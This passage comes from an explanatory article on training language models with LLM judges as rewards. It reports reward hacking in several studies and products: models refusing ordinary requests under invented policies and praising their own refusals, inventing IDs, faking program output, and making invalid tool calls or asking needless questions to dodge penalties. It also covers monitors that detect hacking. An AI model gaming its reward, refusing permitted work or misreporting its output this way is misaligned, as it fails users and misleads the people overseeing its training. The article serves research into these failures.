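Shang and colleagues also developed versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by how much it is likely to harm the particular model being trained. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### False passes usually do more harm than false failures

Suppose a lenient judge wrongly passes 10% of bad responses, a strict judge wrongly fails 10% of good responses, and neither makes any other mistakes. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad responses, both are 95% accurate and have a kappa of 0.9. A team then uses them to train a model on a new kind of request, where only 5% of the model's responses are good. Out of 1,000 responses, the lenient judge passes all 50 good ones and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so about two thirds of the responses it rewards are bad. The strict judge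 passes 45 responses, all of them good.

If the lenient judge's mistakes are random, the model can still improve, because a good response is ten times as likely to pass as a bad one. The mistakes become dangerous when the bad responses that pass share a feature the model can learn to produce.

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake in their arithmetic experiments. To create false failures, they made the checker reject every answer written in English, even correct ones. Almost everything failed at first, but Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, so the error only delayed its learning. OLMo3-7B instead added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A model can usually avoid false failures by giving a different kind of correct answer.

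False passes had worse effects. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a model trained with an accurate checker solved 85.6% of the problems. When the checker passed every response containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model mostly reasoned correctly, but the reward did little to improve it further. When the checker instead passed every response containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output.

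The number of wrong answers a checker accepted did not predict how much it harmed the trained model. One checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, whether too high or too low, and accuracy stalled. Another accepted close answers only if they erred in one particular direction. It made fewer mistakes at the start but trained a worse model, probably because it pushed the model to err consistently in that direction.

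False failures can still harm training. If a judge fails every answer about refunds, the model gets no useful signal and can't learn to handle them. But when errors are systematic, a strict judge is usually safer, which supports Netflix's preference for strictness. That preference looked less suitable for a reward when errors were random.

False passes seem slightly worse than false failures, even when errors are random. In coding experiments from *Rate or Fate?*, two noisy checkers were equally informative by the earlier measure, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes, 16.0 when most were false failures, and 20.8 with a correct checker.

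### Training can tolerate a lot of random noise

The best reply to these concerns is that a reward can often be wrong and still train a good model. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results used as the reward. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the results for a whole group of responses, so good programs failed and bad ones passed.

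With accurate rewards, the model's average score on separate problems was 0.890. Reversing the rewards in up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point, reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. The test used only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than measured.

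The algebra explains why this kind of noise does so little harm. Reversing a group's rewards changes the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is:

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, the rewards still push the model in the right direction on average, at 60% of their normal strength. Reversing the rewards of individual responses did more damage than reversing those of whole groups, because it changed how the responses in a group compared with one another. At 10% noise, the model's best score was 0.864 with individual rewards reversed and 0.891 with whole groups reversed, compared with 0.900 without noise.

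*Checking the Checkers* reports a similar result in mathematics from Lv and colleagues. They reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still improved from solving 4.8% of test problems to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were accurate. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, so one model's tolerance of wrong rewards doesn't guarantee that another model will tolerate them.

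Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute two results that seemed to show that training is robust to noise. They argue that one came from a noisy dataset that still contained correct answers, and that the other relied on random noise, whereas real checkers tend to repeat the same mistakes. In their experiments, they put a model's wrong answers in the answer key. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

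These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error, and an LLM judge makes both. Errors that appear in only some runs of the same prompt resemble the noise that training tolerates, while errors that recur in every run are systematic. A team can separate the two by having the judge score each expert-labelled response several times. If a mistake appears in every run, the team should check whether the affected responses share a feature that the model being trained could learn to produce.

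Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with LLM judges, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges passed more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it passed a program. Each result comes from a single training run, and the judges differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

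Accuracy matters up to a point. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments by Yan and colleagues in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above some minimum, extra accuracy may help little. The paper also cites a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

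### Similar agreement, opposite results

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that agreed almost equally well with a reference judge, then used those judges to train models. The reference was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that scored responses from 0 to 9. They treated its scores as the truth, which gave them about 164,000 labelled examples, far more than experts could have supplied.

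The judges were Qwen3 models fine-tuned on these examples. Non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, were trained to give a score immediately. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, were first trained to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, and then trained with GRPO, which gave them more reward the closer their scores were to the reference judge's. On 738 held-out examples, the best judge of each kind agreed with the reference judge almost equally well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 without reasoning and 0.89 with it.

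Liu and colleagues then used the judges as rewards in GRPO, training three small models on about 117,000 general requests for up to 1,200 steps. All the judges used in training ended up giving the trained models high scores. The reference judge's scores on 1,000 separate requests were very different:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Result according to the reference judge |
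|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.893 | High scores |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.859 | High scores |

Agreement did not predict which judges would work as reward signals. The judge with the highest agreement, which used rubrics that the reference judge had written for each request, led to reward hacking. The two judges at the bottom of the table differed in agreement by less than 0.001 but had opposite results. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the hacking, and penalising the trained model for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent it.

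A Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge earned high scores from the reference judge by using a strategy that had nothing to do with being helpful. When the researchers read about 100 of its outputs, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, invented a policy that forbade them, and added text praising its own refusal. Its scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that it took a long time to discover the strategy.

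Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be effective, since judges trained without it led to ordinary reward hacking. But a judge that learns to reason like the reference judge may also learn its weaknesses, and may only seem effective because the same responses fool both. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no human scores showing whether any of the judges made the models more helpful.

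The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the small Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, used similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. The models trained from Qwen scored lower, so the base model also matters.

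GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may share weaknesses because both come from OpenAI, and newer judges might detect this trick. Liu and colleagues had included rules against manipulative outputs in the reference judge's prompt from the start, and they later added instructions aimed at this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

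## How trained models exploit a judge's errors

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the judge or rubric instead of doing the task better. In 2025 Shopify published one of the few accounts of it from a commercial assistant, Sidekick. Shopify had trained Sidekick's models with GRPO, using judges carefully calibrated to match experts, and found three kinds of hacking. The models explained why they couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. They used customer tags as a catch-all when a request called for a specific field. They also invented IDs and used values that the store's schema doesn't allow.

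The clearest example involves tags, which are free-text labels that merchants attach to customers. When asked to "segment customers with status enabled", the model learned to write the filter `customer_tags CONTAINS 'enabled'` instead of the correct `customer_account_status = 'ENABLED'`. Its filter finds only customers whom a merchant has tagged "enabled", and there may be none. But the query is valid, and the same trick works for almost any request, because the model can copy a word from the request into the filter without learning which field it belongs to.

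These behaviours probably exploited different parts of the reward. The tag filter would pass a syntax check, so only the judge could have rejected it. Ordinary software can check IDs and permitted values, so the invented ones suggest gaps in the validators that gate the judge's score. The refusals may not have depended on a mistake by the judge, because under the example weights used earlier, a refusal scored higher than a harmful failed attempt even when the judge applied every criterion correctly.

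Shopify updated both the validators and the judges to recognise these failures. Syntax validation accuracy rose from about 93% to about 99%, and the judges' average correlation with people rose from 0.66 to 0.75. Shopify reported that the quality of whole conversations after GRPO then matched, but did not exceed, that of the supervised baseline, the model trained only to imitate good examples. In its 2026 account, Shopify claims much better results for the whole loop, but it doesn't give a separate figure for GRPO or mention whether anyone looked for reward hacking.

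Toloka's 2026 account also reports needless refusals, which were one of the two main faults in Sidekick's customer-segmentation and analytics skills. The other was choosing the wrong tool. In one case, the agent had just broken down a merchant's transactions by both location and payment type, but when the merchant asked for more, it refused and told them to pick one of the two.

Toloka doesn't say what caused these refusals, and reward hacking is only one possibility. When Shopify curated training data for Sidekick, it found similar requests with conflicting labels, including queries that had succeeded in production but were marked as refusals in Toloka's data. A model could learn to refuse unnecessarily just by imitating such data. Comparing refusal rates on the same requests before and after GRPO would help separate these two possible causes, but Shopify hasn't published that comparison.

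Models can learn to avoid difficult tasks even when the reward doesn't come from an LLM judge. Cursor, which rewards its coding model based on user behaviour, originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which was less likely to earn a negative reward than attempting the edit.

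### Rising scores and falling quality

Researchers measured this problem before LLM judges became common as rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference in place of human opinion. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices between pairs of responses, then trained a language model using the smaller models' scores as the reward. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the reference model's score rose at first and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

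For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the reference score roughly followed this formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

*d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's response probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and its value there is β times *d*.

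If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when *d* is 2.7. When *d* reaches 7.4, the model is no better than before training. Reducing β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a *d* of 4.5. A slightly better reward model can therefore support much more training, but the score still falls eventually.

Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters didn't help. Its reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and reference scores was similar. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no equally clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the outcome.

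Random noise alone can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the expected true score is:

$$E[X \mid \hat{X}] = E[X] + \left(\hat{X} - E[\hat{X}]\right)\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

*X* is the true score, *Z* is the noise, and $\hat{X}$, the proxy reward, is their sum. If the noise varies as much as the true score, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of real improvement on average. The true score can fall only if the noise behaves differently or the proxy contains some other kind of error, such as a fault the model can learn to repeat.

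The initial improvement doesn't always happen either. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics, with judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows how a model with 1.5 billion parameters changed over 150 steps:

| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
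| 3B judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Check against the correct answer | – | 61% → 65% |

The judges accepted more and more answers, but the model did not get better at mathematics. With the smallest judge it got much worse. The control run in the last row improved by about 5 points on a larger test, so the model could have learned something from a better reward. (A still smaller model showed no clear gain even with the correct answers, so its lack of progress can't be blamed on the judges.)

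The accepted mistakes were often ordinary ones in fluent solutions. In one, the model had to add 5, 8 and 28 pictures. It set out every step correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the solution. A team looking for strange phrases or obvious tricks in the model's output would miss such mistakes.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the same problem with rubrics, in a setting closer to Shopify's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts in some runs and 19,800 science prompts in others. Each prompt had its own weighted list of criteria. The reward came from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b.

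A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference judge. It applied the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly passed since the previous check. They counted a new pass as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it, and calculated:

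$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over every criterion for every test prompt. *w* is the criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the training judge has newly passed it, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the judge newly passes four criteria weighted 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the panel rejects the one weighted 3 and one of those weighted 1. The exploitation rate is then 4/10, or 40%.

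| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak judge, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off, so most of the model's apparent learning in that period was not real. The same thing happened with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts. Both started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so making the trained model four times as large didn't solve the problem.

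Because the rate covers only new passes, it can be 40% even if the judge makes few mistakes overall, and it can rise without the judge making more mistakes. If the model newly meets six criteria and the judge wrongly passes another four of equal weight, the rate is 40%. If the model later newly meets only two and the judge again wrongly passes four, the rate is 67%. Some of the increase may therefore reflect slower learning.

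HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, provides a separate check. GPT-4.1 graded the medical models on 1,000 of its conversations:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Training with the weak judge improved the model for the first 200 steps, then made it worse. By step 450 the model had lost about a fifth of its gain, though it still finished well above where it started. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25%, but the scores they report give 19%.) The weak judge's own scores did not show the decline.

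The remaining errors under the strong judge are harder to assess, because the panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, the strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 75 to 76. By this measure, the strong judge was as accurate as the panel, so some of the 15–28% of new passes that the panel rejected may have been correct. However, the experts had labelled responses from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison may not apply exactly here. Each configuration also had only one training run.

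#### What the judges got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong passes from the four main runs and had language models sort them by cause. The examples below apply their categories to a merchant's request for last month's sales by location and payment type:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires both splits, and the judge passes an answer with one |
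| Unstated content | 34.6% | The criterion requires the answer to state the period, and the judge infers it from the question |
| Imprecise match | 29.4% | The criterion requires net sales, and the judge accepts gross sales |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. So the few errors a team finds before training are a good guide to those that will become more common during it. The team can write responses that meet half of a criterion or only imply the required fact, and see whether the judge passes them.

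The most common error, about a third of the total, was passing a response that met only one of two required conditions. Mehta and colleagues' advice not to split criteria too finely therefore works only if the judge checks every part of a combined criterion.

#### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Calling three frontier models for every criterion at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no other judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, had it write ten responses to each request, and calculated how likely the model was to write those same responses with and without the rubric:

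$$\Delta = \text{average}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If a response averages −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means the model already tends to write as it would if it knew the criteria.

The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three model sizes, stopping when the gap peaked would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping when the judge's score peaked.

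The measure works partly because these rubrics list specific facts for each question. When the untrained medical model was given the rubric, its panel score rose from 0.25 to 0.75, far above any score it reached through training. Four general criteria like Shopify's would give a model much less guidance on what to write, so the gap might be a weaker signal with such rubrics. The measure also treats the rubric as the target, so it can't detect that the rubric is wrong.

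### When the rubric is at fault

Training can produce a worse model even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the version trained with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

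Without the rubric, the panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in every other respect. Their average length grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and they contained more false claims.

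This is probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that a response could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubrics written by experts can have the same imbalance, because listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

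This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers didn't test the explanation by retraining the model with a more balanced rubric. The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. They were told to penalise padding, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. With other instructions, they could have shown a smaller preference for the original model. Practising doctors would need to compare the two models' answers to show which verdict was right.

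HealthBench scores rose throughout most of the same run, but they can't resolve the question because about 76% of the benchmark's weight is also on including things. On HealthBench prompts, the panel without a rubric still preferred the original model overall, but by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. One would expect a smaller gap if the imbalance in the criteria matters.

A better judge limited the damage. According to GPT-5.4, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But replacing the judge can't make up for a standard that the rubric leaves out, as *Checking the Checkers* also concludes from these results.

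For the GraphQL agent, the equivalent failure would be an answer that gives the requested sales figures and then adds ten others in case a criterion covers them. The extra figures would not lower a completeness score, and a judge that checked only the four criteria might not penalize them, but a merchant would have to search for the figure they wanted.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In most training runs, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or exactly when the model began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, treats a judge's score as a sum:

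$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

One judge scored each response against the rubric. A second judge checked only for a chosen feature, and the system added 0.5 to the reward if the feature was present. This let the researchers track the rubric score and the bonus separately. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench, with four biases: particular words, tone (polite or reassuring closing phrases), self-praise, and a fixed structure.

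In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The start of hacking was dated to the step by which the total reward had pulled away from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

| Dataset and bias | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
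| VerInstruct, structure | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in good and bad answers. If self-praise appeared in 10% of good answers and 17% of bad ones, its ratio would be about 0.54.

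Within each dataset, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. GRPO gives credit to a whole response, so a closing phrase that often appears in good answers becomes more common as the model learns to write good answers. The model then has many chances to earn the bonus. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, so training initially discouraged it.

This pattern comes from only six runs, and other factors also affected the timing. On HealthBench, a bonus of 1.0 for the chosen words moved the start of hacking up to step 70, and a bonus of 0.3 delayed it to step 133. Even 0.3 is large if the rubric score runs from 0 to 1, so a model might take much longer to find a subtler bias in a real judge. The researchers suspect that in the two settings without hacking, the model produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

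How quickly a model exploits a bias after finding it depends partly on its abilities. The fixed structure spread slowly, and Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when directly asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger model could probably produce it easily, so results from a 4-billion-parameter model may understate how fast a more capable one would exploit a complicated bias.

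#### Lost improvement

On the benchmarks in the table, training without any added bias raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3 for following instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. All three hacked VerInstruct models scored lower than the model did before training. On HealthBench, only self-praise pushed the score below its starting point. With the other two biases, the model improved slightly, but less than half as much as it did without an added bias.

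Arena-Hard scores showed little of this damage. Hacked models also did well on the benchmark in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bias, even though it was by far the worst at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores to some of the same features.

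### Which weakness a model finds first

A judge usually has many weaknesses, and a model doesn't necessarily exploit the worst one first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which one it will exploit first by multiplying how often the model already produces a faulty pattern by how often the judge accepts it. They call this product exposure.

Suppose a model writes one kind of empty answer once in 1,000 responses, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The model writes another kind five times in 1,000, and the judge accepts it 50% of the time. The first kind earns an average of 0.9 rewards per 1,000 responses, and the second earns 2.5. Training should therefore reinforce the second kind sooner, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

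In 12 main training runs where models exploited the judge, the pattern with the highest exposure always spread first, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. One judge was more accurate overall than the judge it was built from, but on hard problems models exploited it in all three runs and exploited the less accurate judge in only one of three. The more accurate judge had a high acceptance rate for patterns that the model happened to produce, which its average accuracy did not show.

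Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only response that passes. GRPO gives a passing response an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one of eight to pass, but 0.58 if six pass.

These were small models, and the researchers had to plant the patterns in the fine-tuning data because the original model almost never produced them (19 times in about 175,000 responses). But in six further runs, two patterns that together made up 3–4% of the fine-tuning examples were enough for exploitation to begin.

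A loop like Shopify's could introduce such patterns by accident, because the same judge approves the repaired conversations and supplies the reward. If the judge mistakenly approved a few flawed conversations, training the model to imitate them would make those flaws more common just before GRPO started rewarding them. The repair pipeline also uses conversations that the model originally handled badly, so many of them are probably hard.

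### Detecting the start of hacking from training logs

Because CHERRL records when hacking began, Wang and colleagues could test whether a software agent was able to find that point without seeing the hidden scores. The agent received the rubrics and a log of prompts, responses, total scores and step numbers. It could read samples, count phrases and write its own analysis code. In successful searches, it compared early and late responses, formed a theory about what had changed, then narrowed down when the change began.

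| Run | Start of hacking | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, structure | 301 | 383 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 |

The best version of the agent misdated the start of hacking by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the run where a fixed structure spread so gradually that reasonable definitions of the start ranged from step 301 to step 443. A search cost about five cents. General-purpose coding agents also found hacking in every run but dated it less accurately. A simpler monitor, which checked samples from 16 fixed steps one at a time, missed three of the six runs. Including the scores didn't improve its results, probably because a polite closing phrase looks harmless unless someone notices that it ends nearly every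 response.

The agent was less reliable at identifying what had gone wrong. On HealthBench, it described the bias towards particular words as a growth in length, even though it cited the repeated phrase as evidence. Fixing the judge's preference for length would not have removed that bias, so a person still needs to read the responses behind an alert.

All six runs in this test contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The agent also searched complete logs after training had finished. In a loop that updates a live model every day, it wouldn't yet have the later responses that made the change obvious. The agent's estimate for the fixed structure came 82 steps late even with the complete log.

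The dates depend on the judge that supplied the rubric score. Two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from that judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close enough to detect a planted bonus of 0.5, but the judge may have had smaller biases of its own. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which measures hacking by the gap between a training judge and a stronger one, likewise warns that the stronger judge isn't ground truth. If a model finds a weakness both judges share, their scores rise together and the gap stays small.

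## Keeping the judge valid from one update to the next

Every check described so far measures a judge on outputs that existed when the team ran the check. Those outputs soon become out of date because the trained model changes every day and merchants ask new questions when Shopify adds a feature. The product team may also rewrite the rubric.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the same problem for safety tests. Evaluators test one version of a model, but if the model keeps learning, its users soon have a different one. One proposed remedy is to limit how far a model may drift from the tested version before it must be retested. This is easier for Shopify than for a company whose model learns during conversations, because Shopify can test each day's fixed version before release, though it also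 needs to retest the judge.

### How judges age

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on responses from older, weaker models and tested them on responses from newer, stronger ones. Their main experiments used olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers, of which the weaker models solved 17–26% and the stronger ones 42–50%. For each test item, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, presented in both orders. It had to pick the correct response both times, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

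In one experiment, fine-tuning three judge models on older responses, with three training methods each, produced nine judges. All nine did worse on newer responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on newer responses instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Some of the drop may come from harder questions, because a problem that a strong model always solves yields no incorrect responses. But eight of the nine judges trained on newer responses did better on newer responses than on older ones, so familiarity with the responses also matters.

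The judges' accuracy dropped even more on new questions. Singh and colleagues compared accuracy on fresh responses to questions the judges had seen in training with accuracy on responses to questions they hadn't. It was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. A judge for Sidekick could therefore become less accurate when merchants start asking about a new feature, even if the model hasn't changed.

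An obvious remedy is to continue training the judge. Singh and colleagues took judges trained on older responses, trained them further on newer ones, and concluded that this balanced old and new better than training on either alone. The raw scores in an earlier version of the paper, *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025), are less encouraging:

| Judge model | Responses tested | Trained on old | Trained on old, then new | Trained on new |
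|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Old | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | New | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | Old | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Ministral-8B | New | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Old | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-24B | New | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Further training narrowed the gap between old and new responses. But on new responses, these judges were still about 4 points less accurate than judges trained only on new ones, and Ministral hadn't improved. The paper says that the advantage of training from scratch largely disappears, but the figures it gives for this (3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points) match the continually trained judges' gains over the old judges, not their gap to the judges trained from scratch. The extra training lasted only about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 from scratch, so a longer run might do better.

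Except for Mistral, judges trained only on new responses lost little performance on old ones. In this experiment, fresh labels mattered more than preserving what the judge had already learned. The performance of a judge like Shopify's may change differently over time because calibration changes its prompt rather than its weights. The team can check by comparing the judge's agreement with experts on the current model's answers and on answers from a few months ago.

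### Netflix's weekly check

During its online test, Netflix had people label about 300 explanations a week. Kong and colleagues divide each week's sample by whether the judge passed the explanation at the first attempt, passed it after revision, or dropped it. They keep the proportions fixed so that the weeks are comparable. They also oversample newly added titles, which are the most likely to be unfamiliar to the judge.

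The sample includes dropped explanations so that people can find good ones that the judge rejected. But this makes the sample's failure rate different from the rate viewers experience. Suppose half of all explanations pass at the first attempt, a quarter pass after revision and a quarter are dropped, and people reject 5%, 10% and 70% of these groups, respectively. If the sample contains equal numbers from each group, people would reject 28% of it, but only about 7% of the explanations available to viewers.

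At least three people label each explanation, and the judge's results must stay within the previously described band around theirs. Netflix checks this for the whole sample and then for the new titles alone. A result below the band triggers re-tuning on a benchmark that includes the latest labels. A person reviews the new rubric before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one so it can switch back.

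No alert fired during the five-week test, so Netflix has tried the automatic re-tuning only offline. The lack of alerts is weak evidence that the monitoring works. If the new titles in a sample included 15 bad explanations, one mistake would change the judge's specificity by almost 7 points. The raters' results would be just as noisy, which could widen the band. Netflix could test the alert by running a deliberately weakened judge on the same samples to see how bad it has to be before the alert fires.

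The raters also found faults that did not show up in the agreement figures. These included the confusing explanations and stand-up comparisons mentioned earlier, as well as borderline cases that depended on how confident an explanation sounded. A judge can match the raters' labels while both follow a guideline that needs changing, so someone has to read the explanations as well as check the figures.

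Weekly checks may be too slow for a loop like Shopify's, where the model changes about seven times between samples. Some of Netflix's warning signs also work differently there. For example, Kong and colleagues treat a sustained fall in the first-draft pass rate as a sign that the generating model, not the judge, has a problem. In GRPO, the pass rate should rise whether the model is improving or exploiting the judge.

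### Stopping to collect new feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, assume from the start that training will find the judge's errors. They therefore alternate between training the model and correcting the judge:

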